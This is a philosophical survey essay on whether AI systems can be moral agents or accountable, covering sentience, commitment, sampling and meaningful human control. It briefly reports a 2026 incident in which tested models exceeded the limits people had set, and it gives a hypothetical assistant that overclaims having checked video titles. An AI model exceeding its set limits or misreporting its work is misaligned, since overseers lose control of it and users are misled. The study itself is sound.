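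Many philosophers accept that morality can't be fully codified. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically would seem wrong in some cases, however subtle the code. Jonathan Dancy goes further, holding that moral judgement doesn't use general principles at all, because it always responds to the particular case. Others accept principles but think that applying them takes judgement that the principles can't supply.

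Véliz shares their doubts about codes and gives the example of a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. This rule would forbid giving a child a needed vaccination if it made the child cry. The programmer can add an exception, but the machine is still following a stand-in, and it will eventually meet a case that nobody thought to list.

Learned systems cast doubt on the other premise, that a machine needs a moral code. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a programmer can have a machine infer its own principles from many sample cases, without writing any moral principles for it. Semler adds that if the difficulty is that morality can't be codified, it lies in how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

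A trained network that judged well would not show that morality can be codified, even though the network is a computer program. The program consists of arithmetic on a huge collection of numbers, and nobody could read moral principles off it and apply them to the next case. If it counted as a moral code, so would a complete description of a wise person's brain, and McDowell was not making a claim about brains. The argument works only if "code" means the same thing in both premises. It doesn't, because one premise is that machines run on programs, and the other is McDowell's denial that morality can be reduced to principles a person could apply.

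This doesn't show that learned systems judge well. The worry about stand-ins also applies to training, as Semler's complaint about ChatGPT and its raters illustrates. But that is a fault in one way of training machines, whereas Purves, Jenkins and Strawser were looking for an objection to every possible machine.

### Doing the right thing for the right reason

Their other objection would apply even if a machine's judgements were always correct. If an autonomous weapon attacked only legitimate targets, they would say that it still didn't act *for the right reasons*, just as the editor who switched to gardening videos because a licence had run out didn't act for the sake of the subscriber's health.

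Skerker, Purves and Jenkins restate the objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They say that acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. Training a machine on examples doesn't answer this objection, because it changes how the machine reaches its verdicts but doesn't show that the machine has beliefs and desires. Semler reports that Talbot, Jenkins and Purves drew a broader conclusion in 2017, that robots can't make moral decisions or act for reasons because they lack consciousness. She complains that they never explain why consciousness is necessary.

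Skerker and colleagues also suggest that machines can't understand the value of human life because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. This requirement differs from Véliz's, because a creature that felt pain but lived entirely in the present might meet only hers.

They acknowledge that if a weapon can't act for the right reasons, as the right-reasons objection holds, it can't act for the wrong ones either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further and argues that such a weapon is morally preferable to regular troops, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Many people would choose to send the machine into battle, and they could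 do so while agreeing that it doesn't respond to moral reasons.

### Knowing about pain without feeling it

Semler rejects the premises about understanding because she thinks there is more than one way to have the concept of pain. You can think of your own toothache by how it feels, but you think of someone else's as something they are in, want to be rid of and may need help with. Semler calls this second way of thinking the third-person concept. An unfeeling agent could have all of it. The agent would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and fulfil them.

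She considers an objection from the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares moral wrongness with colour. In his example, a blind woman has a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but according to Rodogno she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. An agent without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp part of what "morally wrong" means.

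Semler replies that this sets the standard for having a concept too high. She mentions Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red, but they assume she already had the concept. Semler adds that the blind woman can learn that blue calms people and find out why, or work out that red might suggest anger because it is the colour of fire and blood.

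Véliz could answer that pain differs from colour. How red looks has little to do with why we should stop at a red light, and another colour would have worked as well. But how pain feels is central to why we shouldn't cause it. The blind woman lacks some associations with red, whereas an unfeeling agent seems to lack any experience of what makes causing pain wrong, so it has to take it on trust that pain is bad.

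Semler would reply that we often understand that suffering matters without knowing how it feels. We don't know what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but we understand why hurting one is wrong. She also doubts that a little experience of one's own provides the understanding that Véliz's argument requires. Someone who has occasionally been sad doesn't thereby understand what a person with depression is going through. So it is unclear why having felt something should make the difference between understanding harm and not understanding it at all.

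A natural answer is that you can learn from even a stubbed toe that things can be bad *for* someone, and can then apply this to depression or to an octopus without knowing the details. This is probably the best defence of premise 2. Semler's examples can't settle the matter, because everyone in them has felt some pain.

### Feeling the pull of a reason

Véliz thinks an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason. Semler replies that this mistakes how people usually work for how any agent must work. People make many moral decisions coolly, and sometimes have to decide against what they feel. If we learned that someone had made a long series of careful moral decisions without being influenced by any feelings, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to moral reasons. Feelings can also interfere with acting ethically. The roboticist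 Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't get frightened or frustrated.

Semler also denies that wanting something requires a feeling. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard and share what she knows, and she need not feel anything to have these desires. An unfeeling agent could similarly want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires competing with that one, since it would not enjoy satisfying them.

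One of Semler's arguments is weaker. She says that making feelings necessary for moral motivation conflicts with most philosophers' rejection of psychological egoism. The hedonistic version of egoism holds that people do everything for the sake of their own pleasure. But compassion can move someone to help a stranger even if she isn't helping *in order to* feel better. Véliz needs to claim only that feelings move us, which an opponent of egoism can accept.

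Véliz could also reply that the examples of cool decisions prove too little. A surgeon who cuts without flinching might still be distraught if the patient died. Her feelings are part of her standing concern for patients, even if they play no part in that incision. Semler herself distinguishes the capacity for moral agency from its exercise on a given occasion and says that her thesis is about the capacity, but her examples of cool decisions mostly concern the exercise.

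### Psychopathy and autism

No moral zombies are known to exist, so both sides look for evidence in people with unusual emotional lives. Véliz uses psychopathy to answer the suggestion that greater intelligence would make algorithms moral agents. Psychopaths have general intelligence, and some have a high IQ. They can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is wrong, but they show no real remorse or sympathy. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they don't respond to moral reasons *as* moral reasons and so aren't full moral agents.

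Psychopaths are an obvious difficulty for this view, because they can feel pleasure and pain. Véliz replies that she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and that moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, which depend on sentience, may be necessary too. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that moral emotions may not develop below some threshold of sensitivity. That evidence is a correlation among people who all feel something, so we can't infer from it what a being that felt nothing would lack.

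Autism seems at first to point the other way. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but can still deliberate and judge morally, so empathy isn't necessary for moral agency. Elisa Aaltola replies by distinguishing two kinds of empathy. *Cognitive* empathy is the ability to represent what another person is feeling, and *affective* empathy is the ability to share the feeling. On the account she uses, psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. She concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy, which a being without feelings couldn't have. (These are generalisations about large and varied groups of people, and both philosophers' arguments depend on them.)

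If Aaltola's description is right, autism is a real example of the difference Semler describes between noticing a moral feature and recognising it as a reason. An autistic man might not notice that his remark has hurt his sister, but he might be sorry and apologise as soon as she tells him. So cognitive empathy may help people find reasons without being what makes them responsive to those reasons.

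Psychopathy is harder to interpret. Semler mentions that psychopaths may understand morality well enough and simply choose to ignore it or lack the motivation to follow it. They would then still be moral agents, though bad ones. On Fischer and Ravizza's view they might well be accountable, since an agent who recognises moral reasons needs to react to only one sufficient reason of any kind. Psychopaths may instead be unresponsive to moral reasons because of broader problems with rational self-control. If either explanation works, psychopathy doesn't support the claim that affective empathy is necessary.

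Even then, it would show what happens when a *human being* lacks affective empathy. Human moral development relies heavily on feelings, so a person without the usual ones may have nothing to take their place. A machine may or may not have a substitute for them.

### What valuing would have to be

The two sides disagree most sharply about the premises on valuing. Véliz quotes David Shoemaker's remark that if one could not feel, and therefore could not care, all of one's options would be on an equal footing. Taken literally, this is false of machines, because a route planner ranks its options without caring about any of them. The remark is plausible only if valuing an option involves more than ranking it.

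Valuing could be more than ranking without involving any feeling. Suppose an agent keeps track of a friend's welfare without prompting, gives up other aims to protect it, learns what helps and what doesn't, and objects when others neglect it. One could say that valuing the friend consists in doing these things. A moral zombie would then value things, and premise 4 would be false. Premise 4 is true only if feeling is part of what valuing is, and not just how human beings come to value things.

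Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act doesn't settle whether acting for moral reasons requires feeling. As Semler points out, one can accept that view and still define desire by what it does. Contemporary followers of Hume often define desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action.

Véliz also argues that locking up a robot would only be for show, because nobody can punish something that feels nothing and values nothing. Semler accepts part of this, since praise meant to make an agent happy would be wasted on one that can't be happy. So an unfeeling machine might act for moral reasons even if some of the ways we hold people accountable don't suit it. Véliz also fears that blaming machines would let their designers escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it doesn't bear on whether a machine could act for a moral reason.

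Premise 3 also has to be true of valuing in the felt sense, and human cases cast doubt on that. A mother might be so depressed that she feels nothing for her children, yet still get up every morning and feed them because they are hungry. It would be strange to deny that their hunger is her reason. Véliz could reply that the mother can still feel pain, or that she loved the children before she fell ill. But if the ability to feel pain is enough, the feeling that premise 3 requires need have nothing to do with what the agent values. If past love is enough, what moves the mother now is something that love left behind, and Véliz would have to explain why nothing else could have produced it.

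## The view that accountability needs commitments as well as responsiveness

Someone could reject Véliz's claims about feeling and still think that responding to reasons isn't enough for accountability. Suppose a manager asks the video platform's AI agent whether a subscriber with an eating disorder should get the dieting videos she has requested. The agent considers her illness and says no. In a separate conversation, another manager asks the same question, and the agent considers the subscriber's right to choose what she watches and says yes. The agent responded to a relevant reason both times. A human editor who had given both answers would have to retract one or explain what had changed. The agent doesn't seem to have committed itself to either, so it is unclear what anyone could hold it to.

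### Brandom on commitment and entitlement

The philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around commitments of this kind. He describes conversation as a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Asserting a claim commits the speaker to it and makes them responsible for justifying it if challenged. A speaker with good enough grounds is *entitled* to the claim.

One commitment can bring others with it. In an example that *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) takes from Brandom, anyone who says that a figure is rectangular is also committed to its being polygonal. You can lose an entitlement when you learn new facts. A red sky in the morning entitles you to say that a storm is likely, but perhaps not once you have seen the barometer rising. If a speaker's claims conflict, she has to defend them, repair them or withdraw them. Other people keep track of these commitments and entitlements,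 and Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

A commitment in this sense is a social status, like owing money, rather than a state of mind. A con man who tells investors that his fund is safe is accountable for that claim even though he never believed it.

Now suppose a subscriber recovering from an eating disorder asks the platform's assistant, a language model, whether a yoga channel is suitable for her. It replies that the channel contains nothing about dieting, so she can watch all of it. She asks how it knows, and it says it checked the titles. She points out that the fourth video is about a three-day fast. The assistant apologises, withdraws the claim and suggests another channel.

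The assistant's first reply has the form of an assertion and even draws a consequence, but its entitlement to make that assertion is more doubtful. If it looked up the titles, it had some grounds, but not enough to say "nothing". According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), such overclaiming is a problem because readers use the claim as a premise in their own reasoning, and the model never has to answer for the results. If the assistant had no access to the titles, it made up its grounds and had no entitlement at all.

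The withdrawal looks better because the assistant recognised the conflict and repaired its advice. We expect an editor who withdraws a claim to stop making it, but the assistant's withdrawal may last only as long as the conversation, so the next subscriber who asks may get the original answer.

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tried something similar with a real model. He took one short answer from Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He then pushed the model to use more morally loaded words, and told it to assume an empirical finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its position, but he judged that it didn't clearly take responsibility for withdrawing claims. This is one reader's interpretation of one answer,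 and Muhammad concludes only that such explanations aren't yet clearly moves in Brandom's game.

### Keshet on sampling and choosing

A language model's output can also vary by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a separate procedure picks one, often by a weighted random draw. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, the manager who asks about the dieting videos will get "no" about three times in ten. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this variation amounts to choice. The argument runs as follows:

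1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs *intrinsic intentionality*, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lack both of the things that commitment requires.

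It follows that these systems aren't morally responsible for anything. Keshet explains intrinsic intentionality by comparing a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer with a wrong reading is merely faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

This argument depends on premise 4, and sampling matters less to it than the title suggests. Engineers can remove the random draw by setting a model always to pick the most probable piece of text, and Keshet would still say that the model doesn't choose. Conversely, random activity in a person's neurons might tip a close decision without making it any less hers.

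Keshet supports premise 4 mainly by arguing that training a model to predict text rewards statistical regularities and not truth, and that a model trained only on text never connects its words to the world. Keshet adds that models with cameras or microphones often neglect what these pick up and rely on the text. That suggests these models do have a connection to the world, though a weak one. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, which is true only of the first stage. In later stages, engineers usually have the model produce whole answers and adjust it according to how well those answers score. On Shea's account of representation, learning from feedback is one of the processes that can give a state a meaning of its own. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs isn't enough for meaning, but Shea doesn't say that it is.

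Keshet also writes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in another, "without any capacity to reconcile these outputs". The claim about capacity is too strong, because a current model that is shown both statements will usually try to reconcile them, perhaps by saying that an emergency can outweigh a promise. But it won't look for conflicts between separate conversations, and neither answer constrains what it says in a third.

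The con man creates another difficulty, because if an insincere speaker is committed to what he says, a model's lack of inner endorsement doesn't by itself show that the model isn't committed. Keshet could reply that the con man at least understands what he is doing when he gives his word. That seems right, but then the important question is whether a model understands its own assertions, and the defenders of machine responsiveness already accept that it would have to understand them.

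### Fenoglio on taking part in the practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom to argue that what goes on inside a model doesn't settle the matter. He thinks people and language models communicate, but only the people keep score. They decide whether an output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it. On his view, an output that nobody reads has no standing as a claim, however sensible it is. The model produces outputs for people to assess, but it doesn't undertake commitments or assess anyone else's.

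Fenoglio illustrates this with a security incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in July 2026. Models under test found an unforeseen way to pursue their assigned objective and exceeded the limits people had set. Fenoglio says the models got beyond human control but people remained accountable, because people had chosen the objective and the permissions, and human institutions answered for the breach. This is a good reason to keep blaming the people involved, but it doesn't rule out the models sharing the blame, since two parties can be responsible for the same harm.

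Fenoglio argues that a commitment exists only within a practice in which the parties can challenge and sanction each other, and that language models have no place in any such practice. Greater ability wouldn't give them a place, because his criterion is "not behavioral but positional". He considers experiments in which models accurately describe tendencies they picked up in training, and replies that an accurate self-report isn't yet a commitment that others can challenge. But he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in the practice.

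The positional criterion has trouble accounting for people whom a society excludes. Véliz points out that slaves can be morally responsible agents even though others violate their right to govern themselves. Even if a court refused to hear an enslaved woman's testimony, she would still be bound by a promise to a friend. Fenoglio could reply that she and her friend have a practice of their own. But we think the court is wrong to exclude her, presumably because she can understand a promise and answer for it. If capacities like these give someone a claim to a place in the practice, evidence about a machine's capacities is relevant too.

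Fenoglio says that training on human ratings can't teach a model why an answer is harmful, because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". Here he himself relies on a claim about the system's capacities, and experiments could count against it.

### Whether responsiveness is enough

Keshet's argument is poor evidence that accountability requires commitments as well as responsiveness. Keshet holds that language models don't recognise or evaluate reasons at all, so they would also fail Fischer and Ravizza's test. Showing that responsiveness isn't enough would require an example of an agent that responds to reasons but still isn't accountable.

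Manipulation cases such as Beth's might be examples, but the ownership condition already deals with them. That condition requires agents to see themselves as fair targets for other people's reactions, which is close to being willing to answer for what they do. It is less clear that accountability requires anything more. A careless driver who hits a cyclist is to blame even though he never promised the cyclist anything.

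Defenders of this view can say that by "commitments" they don't mean promises. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an agent is accountable for breaking a norm only if it has a strong enough commitment to that norm. The driver presumably accepts that he should look out for cyclists. But the con man may have no commitment to honesty, and on a simple reading of this view he would be merely incompetent at honesty and not to blame for his lies. It seems more plausible that he is accountable because he could have recognised honesty as a requirement and acted on it, which is a matter of responsiveness. We need his commitment only to explain why the widow can hold him to his word about the fund.

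### Blame and sanction

Even a machine that could be blameworthy might be impossible to hold to account. Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that holding an agent responsible involves some action, such as a penalty, meant to shape its future behaviour, and that it isn't obvious what such an action would be for a language model. Developers can improve the model, but they must first decide how it ought to behave, and improving it offers no recourse if the model already behaves as well as its design allows and still does harm. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* says that language models can't make amends or pay penalties and don't persist as one coherent thing.

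This objection is a serious problem for accountability, but it doesn't affect every kind of responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, for example, defends the blameworthiness of some current systems only in the sense of attributability.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, replies that people can adapt how they hold others responsible to suit unfamiliar targets. He notes that we already fine companies, although a company is unlikely to respond to blame as a person would. He accepts that the responsibility we assign to machines will differ from the fuller kind we ascribe to each other, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. In a follow-up, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he says he looks for responsibility primarily in a community's attitudes and practices.

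People's attitudes to machines can be badly wrong, though. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and insisted that players had found only five items when they had found at least seven. Afterwards, 65% of the players held the robot accountable to some degree, while none would have said this of a vending machine. But experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, so if the players' reactions were enough to make something accountable, a puppet could be accountable.

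The Gradient's own case for punishing robots depends on what future robots could do. It imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers because other enemy troops recently faked a surrender. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007, as Véliz later did, that nobody could punish a machine that can't suffer. The Gradient answers that suffering isn't the only point of punishment. A robot could have "machine guilt", a state that represents the robot's action as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to revise how it evaluates similar actions. To blame someone is to tell them that they did wrong and ask them to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could understand the message and reply, so The Gradient concludes that such a robot could deserve blame without feeling pain. The essay allows that disabling the robot might not strictly be punishment,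 which by definition harms the one punished, but argues that doing so could still express condemnation and teach the robot something.

Blaming a robot must be different from merely fixing it, as engineers do when they retrain the recommendation system. The difference can't just be that the robot learns from criticism, because then anyone who shouted at it could make it "guilty" of having done the right thing. An accountable agent must also be able to judge whether the criticism is fair and reject it if it isn't. If the weapon's commander accused it of cowardice for sparing prisoners and it revised its values in response, it wouldn't be answering for anything. With this requirement added, The Gradient's proposal gives a reasonable reply to Dai, since the robot could consider a penalty as a reason, not just be adjusted by it. This doesn't show that anyone can build such a robot, and The Gradient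 says that they are a long way off.

### Lasting memory

The assistant's withdrawal was unsatisfactory partly because it didn't carry over to the next conversation, so lasting memory might seem to solve the problem. Suppose an AI agent records what it says it will and won't do. In March it tells a subscriber that it won't send her any more dieting videos, and it records this, but in April it sends her another.

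Fleig-Goldstein takes a useful test from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami. Someone with a commitment must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism from others, when she fails to meet it, and to try to do better. A tendency to behave in a certain way isn't enough. Being prone to social media addiction, for example, doesn't commit you to scrolling. By this test, an agent that consults its record only to predict what the subscriber will like has no commitment, even if it never breaks its word. An agent that treats the April video as a failure, tells her about it and changes how it checks its choices comes much closer to having one.

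An agent can be bound by a promise it has forgotten. A man who forgets a promise still breaks it if he hasn't kept it by the agreed day. His friend can remind him, and the subscriber could likewise show a forgetful assistant its old message. But the man can often tell a real reminder from an invented one, whereas a model without its own records may apologise for something it never said. Fenoglio reports that models can only partly recognise their own earlier output, and that this ability depends on how one asks. A reliable record would let the agent dispute false claims about what it said, as well as admit true ones.

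Dai would probably remain unconvinced. She points out that producing an answer doesn't change a model's weights, the adjustable values set in training, and argues that even if it did, the weights would represent the world and not any regard for the sort of agent the model wants to be. Fleig-Goldstein thinks we can avoid such disputes about inner states by looking for what he calls meta-reflection, the capacity to keep pursuing an aim as well as one's resources allow by changing strategy when those resources change. If the agent lost half its memory, for example, it might keep its undertaking by asking the subscriber about restrictions at the start of every session. The strength of its commitment would depend on how severe a limitation it could adapt well to.

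This gives engineers something to measure, but it seems to measure persistence better than commitment. A burglar who changes his methods as his eyesight fails is persistent, but nobody would say he owes it to anyone to keep burgling. How the agent responds to a fair complaint is better evidence that it takes itself to owe the subscriber something.

### How companies make commitments

An airline that sells a ticket in March owes the passenger a flight in July, even if everyone involved in the sale has left by then. Dai applies to AI the conditions for holding an agent responsible that Christian List and Philip Pettit set out in a book about groups. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. A company can satisfy these conditions through its board, its procedures and its staff. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue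 of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, List has since proposed treating some AI systems as similar to group agents.

The airline also has a legal identity that survives changes of staff, people with the authority to sign contracts for it, and money that a court can order it to pay in compensation. The platform's assistant typically has none of these. If it promises a subscriber a refund, she gets one only if the platform honours the promise, so the commitment, if there is one, is the platform's. Lawmakers could supply much of what is missing, for instance by registering an AI agent under a permanent name, giving it a fund to pay claims from and requiring it to answer complaints. Fenoglio leaves open institutional arrangements of this sort.

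But a company is made up of people who understand what a promise is. When a court fines the airline, the airline's managers can be ashamed, argue about what went wrong and change the procedures. So companies show that a commitment needn't belong to any single mind, but they don't show that it can exist without any minds.

A company in which AI agents held every post would be a better test. Suppose that after losing a lawsuit, the agents paid the compensation, worked out which of their practices had caused the harm, and kept to the new terms even when breaking them would have been profitable and hard to detect. Someone could still argue that the company had no commitments because nobody in it understood or felt anything. But that would be Keshet's objection about meaning or Véliz's about feeling, and adding the word "commitment" wouldn't strengthen either.

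## Which mechanism must respond: the model, the agent, or people and machine together

A single AI agent is the work of several parties. One company trains the language model, a video platform writes its instructions, and an engineer decides whether to connect it to a mailbox. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps a mechanism fixed while the reasons vary, so anyone who applies it to the agent must first decide whether the mechanism includes the model, the instructions, the mailbox connection, or some combination of them. That choice can change whether the agent counts as responsive to reasons.

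### What to hold fixed in a machine

Suppose two platforms recommend videos using the same language model, with identical weights, but each gives the model its own written instructions before every request. One platform instructs its agent to recommend videos that subscribers will enjoy and that won't damage their health (the health instructions). The other instructs its agent to do whatever managers request and to disregard subscribers' health (the sales instructions). A manager on each platform requests a month of dieting videos for a subscriber whose file mentions an eating disorder. The agent with the health instructions refuses because of her illness, and the agent with the sales instructions sends the videos.

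Whether the videos came from a reason-responsive mechanism depends on what counts as the mechanism. Suppose engineers repeat the request with other good reasons to refuse, such as that the subscriber is fourteen or that she has begged the platform to stop. With the sales instructions in place, the agent sends the videos every time. If the mechanism is the weights together with the sales instructions, it is unresponsive, because none of these reasons changes what it does. But if the mechanism is the weights alone, the instructions are a circumstance that can vary between tests. Given the health instructions, the same weights produce refusals for good reasons and in an understandable pattern, so the mechanism that sent the videos counts as moderately responsive, and the agent resembles the editor who could have stopped but didn't.

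Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for drawing a mechanism's boundary. They rely on intuitions about when two actions come from the same kind of mechanism, but insist that the description of a mechanism must not already include the action. This excludes the narrowest definition of a machine's mechanism, which fixes the weights, the complete input and every random draw. Only one output would then be possible, so no machine could respond to anything. Under the widest definition, the weights alone, nearly every capable language model would count as responsive, whatever it was doing at the time. Such a model can continue the speech of a saint or a swindler, so an engineer who may try any instructions at all will probably find some that make it refuse for good reasons.

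Whether the instructions are part of the agent's mechanism depends on how they affect the agent. An editor whose manager orders her to disregard subscribers' health can weigh the order against their health and might refuse, so the order is something she responds to, not part of her mechanism. A hypnotist who made her unable to take their health into account would have changed the mechanism. Engineers can find out which case the sales instructions resemble by adding a much stronger reason against following them, such as a nurse's note that the subscriber has stopped eating and watches the videos all day. If the agent then refuses, or at least questions the request, it was weighing the instructions against other things. If nothing in the file could make a difference, the instructions have changed the mechanism and are part of it.

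Some instructions work by misinforming the agent. If the text falsely stated that a doctor had approved every request, an agent that sent the videos would be acting as a sensible editor would with the same information, so its compliance wouldn't count against its responsiveness to reasons.

Tools and memory can also make an agent respond differently from the model inside it. Suppose the platform with the health instructions never connects the agent to the mailbox. The model would respond to a doctor's letter if it received one, but the agent as installed can't be receptive to anything that only the letters contain. Conversely, the other platform could add a small program that blocks dieting videos for anyone with an eating disorder on file. The whole arrangement would then respond to her illness, at least in the way that a smoke alarm responds to fire, but the model inside it still would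 not.

The whole agent as installed seems to be the right mechanism to consider when judging a particular action. Fischer tests the process that actually produced the action, and a model's weights don't act on their own. If that is right, a developer who has tested only the bare model doesn't know whether the products other companies build from it respond to reasons. An agent could also gain or lose responsiveness to reasons overnight because someone edited a paragraph of text.

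### People and machine as one mechanism

Someone wrote the sales instructions, and someone decided not to connect the mailbox. If their decisions shape the mechanism this much, one might count those people as part of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) do roughly this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons, in which many campaigners and governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what that meant.

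Some philosophers think a person's mind can extend into the tools she thinks with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the mechanism behind a human action can likewise include an autonomous machine, and they apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the combination. They also use "system" broadly. As Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, the system for an automated car includes the vehicle and its driver, the surrounding traffic, and the legal and political institutions that govern it.

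In their account, a condition called *tracking* takes the place of reason-responsiveness, and one called *tracing* takes the place of ownership. Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you switch off a tennis final with Federer at match point and conclude that he has won. Unknown to you, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final, in which he beat the same opponent. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you don't know that he won, because you would have believed the same if he had lost. According to Nozick, someone who uses a method to find out whether P is true knows that P only if P is true, she believes it, and two further things hold:

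- If P were false and she used the method, she would not believe P.
- If P were true and she used the method, she would believe P.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track the relevant facts, so that a weapon system, for example, would report children near a target if and only if they were there. They also require it to track the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. Past success isn't enough, because a program that tells wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow may have got every picture right, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

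The relevant people need not include the machine's operator, since designers and lawmakers have reasons too. Their reasons don't have to be good ones, either. Suppose a commander deliberately uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon tracks her reasons and that she is plainly culpable. Meaningful human control is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for the attack, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack is right.

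Tracing extends an idea that philosophers use for drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control his car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With an autonomous system, the earlier decision may be someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that at least one person who designs or uses the system

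1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects.

The same person must both know the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. No one meets both requirements if a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

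This view requires much less of the machine, which need not recognise anything as a reason if a person in the system can. Even the video platform's click-predicting software could belong to a responsive mechanism if an employee read the doctors' letters and took patients off the dieting lists. But responsibility under this view lies with the people, and the view gives no grounds for blaming the software.

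### An automated car

An automated car has to track the reasons of many people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric interpretation of them. If a car can't interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians, engineers can improve it or planners can give automated cars a separate lane. The system includes the road as well as the car, so either change could bring it under meaningful human control.

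The driver's own reasons can conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are simple and close in time to the action, from *distal* ones, such as a plan to get home safely. In their thought experiment, which Kozlovski retells, Lucy wants to drive manually, so her car hands over control. A few minutes later, its sensors detect an obstruction, and Lucy isn't slowing down. The car takes back control because its rule is to respond to a proximal reason only if that reason doesn't conflict with a more distal one.

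The rule gives a sensible result here, but it can't be right in general. Lucy's plan to be well rested for work tomorrow is more distal than her intention to brake for a dog, but the car should still brake. Priority has to depend on how important a reason is, and a reason's distance from the action is a poor guide to its importance.

In 2018, an automated car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while a test driver was on board. Kozlovski points out that designating that driver as responsible isn't enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The driver would also have needed suitable training and a car designed so that she could act on her responsibility. Someone who has watched a car drive itself for hours may not be able to take over in a second.

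*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they have over partially automated cars with measures of how they behave. Collecting both makes sense because a driver can feel in control of a car whose limits she has misjudged.

### Veluwenkamp's objection

The case of the commander with the unlawful weapon shows that "tracking human reasons" is ambiguous. The weapon tracks her reasons perfectly in one sense, but in another it fails to track the strongest reasons she has. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that engineers can't apply the account until someone specifies which sense is meant. Most had taken "reasons" to mean motivating reasons or something close to them, such as intentions and plans. He argues that it has to mean normative reasons.

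He treats a motivating reason as a mental state, typically a belief combined with a desire. He says theories of reason-responsiveness are meant to explain why a drug addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. The addict has motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, but she can't respond to her normative reasons to stop. An account that relies on these theories for its plausibility must therefore be about normative reasons too.

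The commander can still be responsible on this reading. She belongs to the system, and she could have recognised the reasons against the attack and not launched the weapon. But the reading creates a problem about how to pick out the responsible person, which Veluwenkamp sets out as an argument:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
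2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.

The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. An *agent-relative* reason refers to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, you don't share that reason. An *agent-neutral* reason doesn't refer to the person who has it. If I should visit her because the visit would create a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could create as much has an equally strong reason to do so. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

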